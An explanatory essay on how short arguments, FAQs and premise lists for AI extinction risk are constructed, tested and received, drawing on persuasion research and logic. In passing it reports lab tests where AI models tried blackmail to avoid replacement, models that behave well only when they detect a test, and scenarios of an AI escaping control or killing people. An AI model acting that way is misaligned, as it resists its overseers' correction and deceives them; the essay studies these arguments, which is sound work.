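# Short arguments, question-and-answer explainers and premise lists for AI risk: how they are built, tested and received

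## What these formats are and what they are for

The claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, often reaches the public in a short, abstract form, such as an argument of a few steps, a page of questions and answers, or a numbered list of claims. Researchers, advocacy groups and bloggers write these texts for people who will not read a book on the subject. Critics write them too, usually to find the weak step in the argument. The shortest version is one sentence: we are building minds smarter than us that we cannot yet control.

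That sentence contains two premises, which are claims the reader has to accept for the argument to work. The first is that AI companies are building something smarter than people, and the second is that nobody yet knows how to control such a thing. The writer leaves out the conclusion, that we are in danger, because most readers infer it themselves. They also assume, mostly without noticing, that something smarter than us and outside our control would do us serious harm. This is an unstated premise, a claim the argument needs but the writer has left out.

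### The terms

*Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument can be valid even if its premises are false, as in this example: all toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is also true. For example, if Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn, and she does not own a Honda, the argument that she owns a Saturn is sound.

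Taken literally, the one-sentence case is invalid, because both premises could be true of a harmless machine. Adding the missing premise makes it valid but gives readers one more claim to doubt. The encyclopedia also notes that a flaw in one argument for a conclusion does not prove the conclusion false, so a critic who finds a flaw in the one-sentence case has not shown that AI is safe.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at almost all relevant tasks. A chess engine that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it would also have to beat people like the best chemists, diplomats and programmers at their own work. According to the blogger Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, this is roughly what the heads of the large AI companies mean by "superhuman". *The Basic Case For Doom*, a 2025 blog post with a similar four-step argument, does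 not define the term, and one commenter asked whether it meant 10 percent smarter than a human or a hundred times smarter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term with a lower bar. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, defines it as a hypothetical system that at least equals people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

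Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A company that rewards a chatbot for users' approval, hoping for helpful answers, may fail at this and get a chatbot that flatters them instead. The same glossary defines control separately as the ability to influence what a system does, including by halting it. The one-sentence case mentions only control. A reader could fairly reply that a system with the right goals would need less control, so longer versions usually include a step about goals.

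Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A robot that only wants to fetch coffee and one that only wants to fetch tea both have a reason to stay switched on, because neither can fetch anything once it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an online essay, quotes his version and points out that it is too weak to support a case for extinction by itself. That case needs a stronger claim, that a wide variety of goals would favour strategies that kill everyone, given the opportunity.

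An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. If AI systems permanently made every important decision, that would be an existential catastrophe even if people lived in comfort.

Finally, P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a 25 percent chance that things go "really,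 really badly". The three men were answering different questions, since Hubinger's estimate is limited to the next decade and Amodei's could include outcomes in which nobody dies.

### Grant, object, estimate

A short argument makes a case in two to four premises and a conclusion, and its writer wants the reader to accept each premise. Linch's version says that companies are building minds that will surpass us, that these minds will pursue goals we can't specify or check, and that this can therefore end very badly. A reader who accepts each step should find the conclusion hard to reject. *The Basic Case For Doom* explicitly asks readers to take its four steps one at a time, set aside the inconvenient consequences of believing them all together, and see whether any looks obviously false. This is effective, but it achieves less than it seems to, because readers can fail to find a premise obviously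 false and still not think it true. The post's own author gives the step about alignment failing only a 30 percent chance.

A question-and-answer explainer, or FAQ, is for readers who have questions and objections. The writer tries to anticipate these and arranges the text around them, so that someone with a single doubt can go straight to it without having accepted anything earlier on the page. The format depends on the writer anticipating the objections correctly. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* is an early example. For readers who expect plenty of warning, Alexander describes a world in which people see human-level AI coming twenty years ahead, then have another fifty years in which some of them are still smarter than the machines and can test and reprogram them. He concedes that there would be little point in planning now if that were the case. The FAQ then turns to a "moderate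 takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to above it relatively quickly. The concession is useful because sceptical readers can see from it which assumption the disagreement depends on.

The premise list breaks the case into numbered claims for the reader to judge separately, often by assigning a probability to each. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, published in 2024 by Katja Grace and two co-authors, has ten arguments, most of them laid out as numbered premises with selected counterarguments underneath. One compares AI to a new species. Its premises are that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, that a species with abilities superior to ours would dominate us in the same way, and that AI will in effect be such a species. A counterargument directly below is that elephants are much more intelligent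 than beetles but do not seem to have dominated them. A reader can assign 80 percent to one premise and 20 percent to the next, and see how likely the whole argument then is. *The Basic Case For Doom* becomes a premise list when it notes that 50 percent on each of its four steps gives one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. A single page may therefore combine formats, with an argument for the reader to accept at the top and probabilities to estimate further down.

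All three formats differ from the scenario, a concrete story with actors and dates that ends in catastrophe or its avoidance. An argument can predict an outcome without specifying the events that lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, use both an argument and a scenario in one book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they justify the abstract argument by comparing it to chess, where anyone can predict that a strong engine will beat a human player without being able to name a single move. They also include a fictional story about an AI that escapes human control. The story helps readers who cannot picture how software could hurt anyone, but a reader who finds one turn of the plot silly may reject the argument along with it.

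### From long books to four steps

The short forms came after the long ones. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) each run to about 350 pages. People who doubted the case often wrote the condensed versions. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk against what the speaker considers an alarmist view, first lists the premises that Bostrom's argument needs, starting with the uncontroversial one that thinking minds exist. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) likewise sets out the case in numbered steps before listing the gaps in it.

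The philosopher David Chalmers also asked whether there was a canonical source for the argument, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replies to that request with five premises. It also warns that people who expect disaster came to that view by weighing many lines of evidence, and found different ones persuasive, rather than by crisp deduction. If that is right, a numbered argument serves more to organise a discussion than to record why anyone believes the conclusion, and refuting one premise may move its defenders less than a critic would hope.

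The best-known short text on AI risk, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence with no premises. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023 to declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a worldwide priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble was more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories included the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, according to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

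The statement deliberately leaves out the reasons. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, as HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports. Each added premise would have lost signatures. The reader gets only testimony that people who should know are worried. Testimony can carry weight, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a long statement of the case, quotes the sentence near the top. But it persuades readers only as far as they trust the signatories. AI Impacts lists expert opinion as one of its ten arguments but notes that, as far as it knows, none of the expert groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

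In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is the conclusion of a short argument, in conditional form. The book begins with the reasoning, follows it with a fictional story, and ends with a call to stop. Kraus (2025) reviewed it for the website Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and, as the headline suggests, was not convinced that the matter was settled.

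The four-step cases of 2025 and 2026 are partly a reaction to this style of writing. *The Basic Case For Doom* opens by complaining that the parables, philosophical asides and complex metaphors in Yudkowsky's work hide a fairly simple argument. In a post explaining the thinking behind the four steps, Linch (2026) similarly criticizes earlier introductions for surplus detail, insider jargon and replies to objections that no newcomer has raised. Linch also admits to committing some of these faults again.

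### Understanding, belief, concern, action

*KISS AI Safety*, a blog post in favour of plain language, offers a four-sentence pitch. Its author says he or she has tried it, even on non-technical people, and that it works. "Works" could mean that listeners understood the argument, believed it, became worried, or did something they would not otherwise have done. These are separate aims, and the same text can achieve one and fail at another.

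Readers understand the case if they can restate it correctly, including the parts they reject. They can understand it without believing it. Grace, for example, carefully reconstructed the argument and used the reconstruction to look for gaps.

Belief means that readers think the conclusion is true, or at least more likely than they did before. Linch separates this from concern by asking readers, before the essay's last step, whether any of the points so far seems implausible, and then whether, if the points are true, that is comforting. A reader can find every point plausible and still be unconcerned, and another argument for the premises would do little for that reader. Noah Wilson, arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum for more media outreach, quotes the research group Rethink Priorities on something similar in the general public. American adults see a non-negligible risk of AI causing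 extinction within 50 years, but still generally expect AI to do more good than harm. In Wilson's view, the public supports AI safety but doesn't treat it as a priority. Opinion researchers would say it lacks salience, meaning that people rank it low among the issues that matter to them.

People can also be alarmed by an estimate of AI risk without having seen the reasoning behind it, as many were after a resignation at Anthropic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon left with a public post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which drew over 110 million views, and Hubinger gave his figure of over 10 percent in support of it. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. It says the public heard the number more as passengers would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe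 for the next generation of aircraft. This is a news outlet's impression and not a measurement, but it fits the panic that followed.

Of the aims a short text can have, prompting action is the easiest to neglect. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon for not telling frightened readers what anyone is supposed to do about the risk. Some writers do give advice. *The Basic Case For Doom* ends by recommending a guide to careers in AI safety, though few of the people who saw Coxon's post could have followed that advice.

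## Choosing the conclusion and the premises

There is no standard short argument for AI risk. The published ones start from different premises and reach conclusions of very different strength. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics tell them their work will destroy the world but offer no single text they could answer.

The table below compares seven of these arguments. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), has the simplest, with two premises. *The Basic Case For Doom* and Linch's essay have four steps each. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), puts its argument as a conditional, a claim of the form "if this, then that", short enough to fit on a book cover. The last three are entries from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the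 blog version of the list by Grace and her co-authors.

| Case | Premises, shortened | What a reader accepts along with them | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues | AI will become extremely powerful; if it does, it will destroy humanity | No scientific barrier and no lasting ban will stop it; alignment and human oversight will both fail | AI will destroy humanity |
| *The Basic Case For Doom* | We will build superintelligence; it will have long-term goals; we won't be able to align it; unaligned, it will kill everyone or do something as bad | The AI will have a motive to kill, the means to do it, and nobody able to stop it | "a non-trivial chance" that AI kills everyone in the next few decades |
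| Linch | Companies are building AI that will beat people at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks; many such systems will seek goals in the real world; we can't specify what they want or verify what they'll do | Their goals will differ from ours, and the more capable side gets its way | "This can all end very badly" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (title only) | None | The builder uses something like today's methods, and no builder is an exception | If anyone builds it, everyone dies |
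| AI Impacts, non-aligned agents | AI systems will pursue goals; humans won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare; the systems will be competent enough to gain power | Competence beats every other form of power in the end | AIs will control the future, against human interests |
| AI Impacts, second species | Humans dominate animals through superior cognition and coordination; a superior species would dominate us; AI will in effect be one | Ability, rather than accumulated culture, explains human dominance | AI will dominate humans |
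| AI Impacts, catastrophic tools | Some non-AI technologies would endanger humanity; AI will speed up their development and widen access to them | Somebody will use them | AI development poses an existential risk |

### The conclusion

The writer should settle the conclusion first, because it determines how strong the premises have to be. Linch concludes only that things can end very badly. That follows if many of the new systems have goals and the companies' attempts to shape those goals might fail. To conclude that "everyone dies", a writer has to show that no builder gets the goals right, that no defence works, and that the outcome is death rather than something milder. A reader who can think of one plausible exception can reject that claim.

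The weaker conclusion, that AI could end very badly, is easier to defend but commits the reader to very little. Surgery can end very badly too, and people still have operations. *The Basic Case For Doom* compares the risk to letting your five-year-old drive you down the freeway, which is not certain to kill you but is still a bad idea. This comparison adds a premise about how much risk is worth taking, and a reader who expects AI to cure cancer may well reject that premise. A reader who is convinced that everyone will die doesn't need it.

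Stating the conclusion as a conditional also reduces what the argument has to prove. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes no prediction about whether anyone will build superintelligence, so even a reader who thinks it impossible can accept the title. Lawfare's review observes that Yudkowsky and Soares focus mainly on what might happen if engineers succeed. The difficulty is in showing that everyone would then die. In the book, they narrow the condition to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. A critic who replies that some future method might be safe therefore refutes only the title's broader claim.

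Writers also have to choose which harm to name. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "destroy humanity" loosely, to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, though many writers would call that an existential catastrophe too. So two people who expect the same future could disagree about whether the argument's conclusion is true.

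The same three philosophers also choose a long time frame, a few thousand years. This makes their first premise much easier to accept, because a reader who expects no superintelligence this century may still expect one by the year 4000. It also makes the second premise harder to reject because, they argue, small risks tend to add up over such a long period. If the risk were a constant 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of getting through 3,000 years would be about 5 percent. But the long time frame also makes the argument less urgent. *The Basic Case For Doom* makes a claim about the next few decades, and Linch says it is unclear whether the wait will be three years or thirty.

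### How many steps

A two-premise argument looks simple because it combines several claims in each premise. Cappelen and colleagues ask how each of their premises could be false, and find four "survival stories". The first premise fails if the science needed for powerful AI proves too hard, or if humanity bans the research. The second fails if powerful AI systems have no goal that our destruction would serve, or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that do. This framing shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who must say which story they expect to come true instead of only criticising a prediction.

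A campaigner for a ban would be unwise to use this version unchanged, because anyone who accepts the first premise has accepted that no lasting ban will happen. Linch avoids the problem by saying in the supporting text that the companies will probably succeed "without anybody to stop them", and the conditional title also avoids it.

*The Basic Case For Doom* has four steps and separates having goals from having the wrong goals, which helps because many people accept the first and doubt the second. But the last step would be clearer as two, since it needs the AI to have a reason to kill people, to be able to, and to face no defence that works. The author argues for the reason with instrumental convergence and for the ability with chess, where the best human no longer has a chance against the best program.

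Linch's version has four numbered lines, three premises and a conclusion. The text under the fourth heading and the closing summary add another premise, that if you share the world with far more capable beings who want different things, by default you don't get what you want. A newcomer who reads only the headings will miss it. Two of the headings also combine two claims each. The second combines having goals with acting in the real world, though according to a footnote the essay mostly argues for the goals. The third combines being unable to specify what an AI will want with being unable to verify what it will do.

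More steps make it easier for readers to say where they disagree, but each extra step gives them another chance to disagree and, if they attach probabilities, lowers the combined probability. A reasonable rule is to split a step if many readers will accept one half and reject the other. By that rule, goals and robots should be separate steps, while "specify" and "verify" can probably stay together. The writer can check whether the steps lead to the conclusion only after fixing the wording.

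### Agents or people

Most of the cases in the table involve AI systems that pursue their own goals, an idea many newcomers find strange. One commenter on *The Basic Case For Doom* asked whether the goals would be the AI's own or ones we had given it, and why it would develop its own when every incentive favours machines that follow ours. Another thought an AI was unlikely to have fully independent long-term goals, but was still worried. This commenter argued that people have always been prone to large-scale harm and that AI could be a horrifically effective tool for it, perhaps ten times as risky as nuclear weapons.

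The catastrophic tools argument suits that second commenter, because an AI that helps thousands of people design a lethal virus needs neither goals of its own nor superintelligence. The argument has other weaknesses, though. AI Impacts notes that developing a terrible technology doesn't make its use highly likely, and that technologies deadly enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. The remedies also differ. Because an AI that faithfully carries out a terrorist's wishes is aligned with the terrorist, alignment research does little against misuse, and controls on access might do more.

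The argument that AI Impacts calls "powerful black boxes" requires neither malicious actors nor AI systems with goals. Like Linch's third step, it starts from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of building them part by part, so they don't understand the mechanisms that result. Technology that nobody understands is more likely to have unwanted effects, which could be catastrophic if the technology is powerful enough. A reader who dislikes talk of machines wanting things may find this argument easier to accept, but it is also easier to dismiss, because "undesired consequences" can fall far short of threatening humanity.

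Cappelen and colleagues define their premises broadly enough to cover both misuse by terrorists and AI systems that go rogue, which leaves the reader with no definite picture of the danger. Using several arguments instead of one may not make a short text much stronger either, because, as AI Impacts cautions about its own ten, different lines of reasoning often concern the same scenarios and use the same evidence.

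### Whether to use an analogy

The second species argument is an analogy. Readers already accept its starting point, that humans dominate other animals, but they also know enough about animals and history to look for cases that don't fit. AI Impacts offers two besides its elephants and beetles. Human dominance may come less from individual brainpower than from culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on. And powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, while most colonised countries eventually became independent. The second objection doesn't refute the argument's conclusion, which is only that AI will dominate us, but a writer who wants to conclude that AI will cause our extinction needs a further argument.

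Experiments mildly support using a metaphor. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, which pools studies comparing metaphorical with literal wording, found an average advantage of r = 0.07, a correlation where 0 would mean the wording made no difference and 1 that it decided everything. The figure rose to 0.42 when writers used a single metaphor that was new to the audience and about something familiar, introduced it early and didn't extend it. That figure is probably too high to plan around. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 91 such comparisons and also got an average of 0.07. They calculated that the effect in a new comparison would most likely fall between −0.12 and 0.25.

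Still, following the advice has no downside. The example of the five-year-old driver is brief and fresh, though it comes in the last paragraph. It also illustrates why a small chance of disaster matters, not how AI would cause one, so it can't replace any of the four steps.

### Jargon and other faults

In the post that introduced the essay, Linch (2026) lists six faults in earlier introductions to AI risk: too much detail, jargon, replies to objections that no newcomer has raised, overly complex analogies, remarks about the argument itself (such as how the author disagrees with Yudkowsky), and a tendency to sound like science fiction. Linch thinks sounding like science fiction may have been accurate in the past but is unnecessary in 2026.

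Linch admits to three of the six. The essay includes extra detail because Linch naturally writes that way and because it wasn't entertaining without it. It also has some shadow-boxing. Linch thinks the ideal introduction would answer objections so subtly that readers never noticed, but could do this for only a few objections. The essay has less jargon than many earlier attempts but is "far from no jargon".

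The essay does have the faults that Linch admits. It uses terms that a newcomer may not know, such as "base model" and "evaluation aware", and includes an aside about the obscene songs that the chatbot Grok can produce. Its details also go out of date. In February 2026 Linch wrote that AI systems could often plan over several hours; by December they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A fourth fault may be that one of its examples sounds like science fiction. To explain how humanity might die as a side effect, Linch suggests that data centres could run more efficiently without an atmosphere. The "super duper nanotechnology" that destroys the oxygen in *The Basic Case For Doom* sounds like science fiction too.

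The six faults are one experienced writer's opinion, and nobody has tested whether removing them changes what readers think. Plain words can also cause problems. In the third step, Linch writes about what "these minds will want" instead of mentioning alignment, and anyone can follow that. But "minds" and "want" raise questions about consciousness, and Linch later has to explain that the argument doesn't require it. *The Basic Case For Doom* has to do the same for "goals". "Agent" and "alignment" each need a definition, but after that they raise fewer side issues.

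### Hedged or flat

Yudkowsky and Soares state their claim without qualification and add that they do not mean it as hyperbole. *Book Review* calls the book the best long explanation of the case and agrees with the claim, except that it would put "probably" before "dies". *The title is reasonable* defends the wording. Its author is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but thinks the title is probably true, and objects to people who treat it as bad intellectual manners.

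A flat claim may put off potential allies. A post headed *Would it have been better to use a title that fewer people ...* raises the possibility of a title like "everyone loses", which the whole community concerned with existential risk could have backed, and concludes that this would "maybe" have been better. A flat claim also raises the standard of proof. Barnett and colleagues begin their criticism by describing the kind of evidence one would expect from a book with that title.

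Forceful language might be worth these drawbacks if it persuaded more people, but there is little sign that it does. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's reanalysis of message design choices, the intensity of the language had an average effect of 0.02, which is close to nothing. This doesn't settle the question, because intensity is different from certainty, and a writer can be passionate but unsure. But it does suggest that writers may as well state how confident they really are. Linch mixes the two styles, using "will" in the first two premises and "can" in the conclusion, which may suit readers who want a clear argument that doesn't end with a confident prediction.

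### Saying the conclusion out loud

Some writers leave the conclusion unstated and let the reader draw it. In *Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect*, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe explains the appeal of this approach. Every stated claim gives readers something more to object to. A blunt conclusion may insult readers by stating the obvious, or annoy them so much that they shift toward the opposite view. Readers who complete the reasoning themselves may also find it more convincing. O'Keefe tested these ideas with meta-analysis, which combines many experiments to estimate an average effect.

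Messages that state their conclusion are, on average, more persuasive than the same messages with the conclusion left out. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports an average effect of about r = 0.10 across 17 experiments that compared the two. Roughly, this means that if you picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the explicit version would be the more persuaded about 56 times in 100. O'Keefe found no evidence that the advantage depended on how educated the audience was or whether it agreed at the start. In 18 experiments, detailed recommendations were also more persuasive than general ones, again with r at about 0.10.

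Spelling out the support also helped. In *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*, O'Keefe had expected that it could help or hurt, since a full argument gives critics more to attack but may also make its author seem honest and well informed. Naming the sources of information had an effect of about 0.07 across 13 studies. Those studies mostly used sources that audiences would respect, so citing an obscure blog may do nothing. Setting out the premises and reasoning in full had an effect of about 0.14 across 18 studies, the largest of the four effects.

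These are averages, and the effects vary a lot from one text to the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated where the effect in a new comparison would probably fall. The range was −0.19 to 0.37 for stating the conclusion and −0.11 to 0.37 for explicit arguments, so either could make a particular text less persuasive. Only 2 of the 30 design choices they examined had a range entirely above zero. One was the amount of evidence, with an average of 0.23 and a range of 0.04 to 0.40. This is a problem for short formats, because writers usually cut evidence first when they shorten a text.

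It is also unclear how far any of this applies to AI. The studies that O'Keefe describes tested messages such as condom advertisements and advice on dental care. *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) reports that a second meta-analysis also favoured explicit conclusions, except in advertising, where readers already know that they are being asked to buy something. A warning about AI is partly like an advertisement, because readers can easily guess that the author thinks AI is dangerous, but they can't guess whether the author wants them to support a treaty, donate or change career. If the results do carry over, writers should use any spare words to state what they want readers to do.

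### Cutting a case to 60 words, then to 20

Linch's essay runs to roughly 2,500 words. Here is the same case in 60:

> Tech companies are building AI that will outdo people at nearly every task that matters economically or militarily. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world. Nobody can program those goals or check them. Developers can only train the systems and hope they end up with the right goals. Where their goals differ from ours, the systems will get their way, and this could end very badly.

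All of Linch's numbered lines are still there, along with the premise that Linch leaves out of the headings. The cut has removed:

- the evidence, such as the company chiefs' stated aims, the experts who in 1997 expected superhuman Go to take another hundred years, and the lab tests in which AI models tried blackmail to avoid replacement
- the account of training, in which a system first learns to predict text from several thousand libraries' worth of it, and developers then condition it to behave like a helpful assistant
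- the reasons why its goals would differ from ours, for instance that it may learn to behave well only when it detects a test, or may meet situations unlike anything in its training
- the ways people could die, either because the AI strikes first to prevent interference or rivals, or as a side effect of its other plans
- the reassurance that none of this requires the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone
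- the concessions that current safety methods might work and that governments could agree to slow down

The third of these losses is the most serious. That AI's goals will differ from ours is now an assumption, made in the phrase "Where its goals differ from ours" without explaining why. Linch's own closing summary, which is 61 words long, has the same gap. It also ends more mildly, with humanity not getting what it wants.

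Cutting to 20 words leaves this:

> Companies are building AI smarter than us, with goals nobody can set or check. That could end badly for everyone.

"Smarter than us" replaces the phrase about economic and military tasks, so the reader no longer knows how much smarter, or at what. Without "many of these systems", the sentence seems to cover every AI that companies build. It no longer mentions the real world, so people can picture a very clever chatbot and wonder what harm it could do. It also omits training, which hinted at why companies would build something whose goals they can't set. The most serious omission is the step in which the AI gets its way, because without it a reader can reasonably ask, "so what if it's smarter?"

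The conclusion takes up six of the 20 words. A writer could drop it, as the one-sentence case does, and use the space to restore the mention of the real world. O'Keefe's averages show a small advantage for keeping it, but readers may supply a conclusion this obvious for themselves.

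## Checking that the conclusion follows

The premise missing from the one-sentence case ("we are building minds smarter than us that we cannot yet control") is that such minds would do us serious harm. It bundles several claims together, and a reader may accept some and reject others. Here is the case with each claim on its own line:

1. Companies are trying to build AI smarter than us, and they will succeed unless somebody stops them.
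2. When they succeed, nobody will know how to control what they have built.
3. The AI will pursue goals that conflict with ours so badly that we would suffer a catastrophe if it achieved them.
4. It will be able to achieve them even if people resist.
5. Nobody will stop the companies beforehand or the AI afterwards.
6. So there will be a catastrophe.

The original sentence contains half of the first line and a weaker version of the second. "We are building" describes an attempt, which may fail. "Cannot yet" describes today, but the argument needs a claim about the day the AI arrives. Someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years and a good method of control in ten can accept the whole one-sentence case without worrying.

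The conclusion follows even without the premise about control, because an AI that has disastrous goals, can achieve them and meets no obstacle will achieve them. Lack of control is instead a reason to believe two of the other premises. If nobody can control the AI, nobody can make sure that its goals suit us, or switch it off when they don't. A writer who proves that control is unsolved still has to argue that the AI will have dangerous goals, because something that nobody controls can be harmless, as most neighbours are.

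Most writers only want to conclude that we are in danger, so they can replace each "will" in the argument with "may". But the conclusion may then not follow, because two things can each be possible without being possible together. A man may spend Saturday in Oslo, and he may spend it in Rome, but it doesn't follow that he may spend it in both. Similarly, an AI may be simple-minded enough to chase a disastrous goal, and it may be clever enough to defeat us, but a critic can still ask whether one machine could be both.

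### What a short case can fairly leave out

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Aristotle gives an example in *Rhetoric* about an athlete called Dorieus. To show that Dorieus won a contest whose prize was a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown, so the hearer adds that premise.

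According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, an enthymeme is a public speaker's proof, which normally shows that a conclusion follows from opinions the audience already holds. Aristotle recommended brevity because he had in mind an audience that could not follow a long chain of reasoning. He did not define the enthymeme by what it leaves out, so one with every premise stated would still be an enthymeme.

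Aristotle also warned against starting an argument too far from its conclusion and against spelling out everything, including what the audience already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* illustrates both mistakes with the argument that the Scythians have no flute players because they have no vines. This starts too far from its conclusion, since few listeners believe that flute players live only where there is wine. The speaker could fill the gap by explaining that flute playing flourishes at glittering parties, that such parties need drunken guests, that drunken guests need plenty of wine, and so on, but that would be the second mistake.

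The one-sentence case is closer to the Scythians than to Dorieus, because its missing premise, that an uncontrolled AI would want something harmful and would get it, is not a familiar fact like the Olympic crown. Leaving the premise out is fair if the audience believes it and would still believe it after seeing it in writing. Alignment researchers will supply it and know the arguments for it. People who think of AI as a chatbot might supply it on impulse, then withdraw it as soon as somebody asks why a chatbot would want anything.

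An omission can also hide a weak premise. Lander University's *Enthymemes*, a teaching page on logic, quotes the logician John Neville Keynes's observation that people seldom state fallacious arguments in full, because the fault would then be easier to see. Critics can also misrepresent an argument by supplying a less plausible premise than the writer had in mind. For example, an unfriendly reader of "Mary does well because she pays attention" could supply the false premise that all attentive people do well, when a fair reader would supply only that many do.

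The same page lists three rules from the logician Michael Scriven. The added assumptions should be strong enough to support the conclusion, no stronger than necessary, and close to what the arguer would probably believe. By these rules, a critic of the one-sentence case shouldn't add the premise that creations smarter than their makers always destroy them, which is false because many children are smarter than their parents and don't destroy them. If the writer concludes only that we are in danger, the premise "An AI whose goals nobody chose could well pursue some of them at our expense" is enough.

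### One word with two meanings

An argument with no missing premises can still fail if a word changes meaning partway through. This is hard to spot because the repeated word makes the premises look connected.

"Smarter" is one such word. The evidence that companies are building smarter AI comes largely from mathematics, programming and science. To defeat people who resist it, an AI would also need to be better than them at persuasion, secrecy and long-term planning, and to have access to money or machines. An AI could be far ahead of us in the first group of abilities and behind in the second.

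Developers lack "control" of today's chatbots in the sense that they can't guarantee what the chatbots will answer, but they can still take them offline. Most of the evidence that control is unsolved concerns the first sense, unpredictable behaviour, while the catastrophe requires a loss of control in the second sense, where nobody can shut the system down.

The word "goal" causes the most trouble. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chess engine as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces and lays traps. In that sense, many AI systems already have goals. But the engine pursues its goal only on the board and doesn't try to stop its owner from closing the laptop. The argument requires a system that pursues a goal in the wider world for long enough to come into conflict with us.

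Replacing the suspect word with a full description, and using the same description everywhere, fixes the problem. "AI that beats people at mathematics will overpower every government" may be true, but it clearly does not follow from the definition of "smarter".

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a charge of this kind against what they call the standard argument for existential risk from AI. They reduce it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like the axes of a graph. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

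Müller and Cannon think the premise about superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis are both true if each is about a different kind of intelligence. The first concerns general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities, each to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. But the argument is then invalid, because its premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

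They think that using one kind of intelligence throughout doesn't help. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can step back from a goal, ask whether it is worth pursuing and change it. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this wastes their life, and a mind that far exceeds ours in virtually everything should be able to do the same.

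Suppose instead that both are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is not dangerous, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare the difference to that between a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine with the general's breadth of view would discover that killing everyone would help it win at Go, but not that some things matter more than Go.

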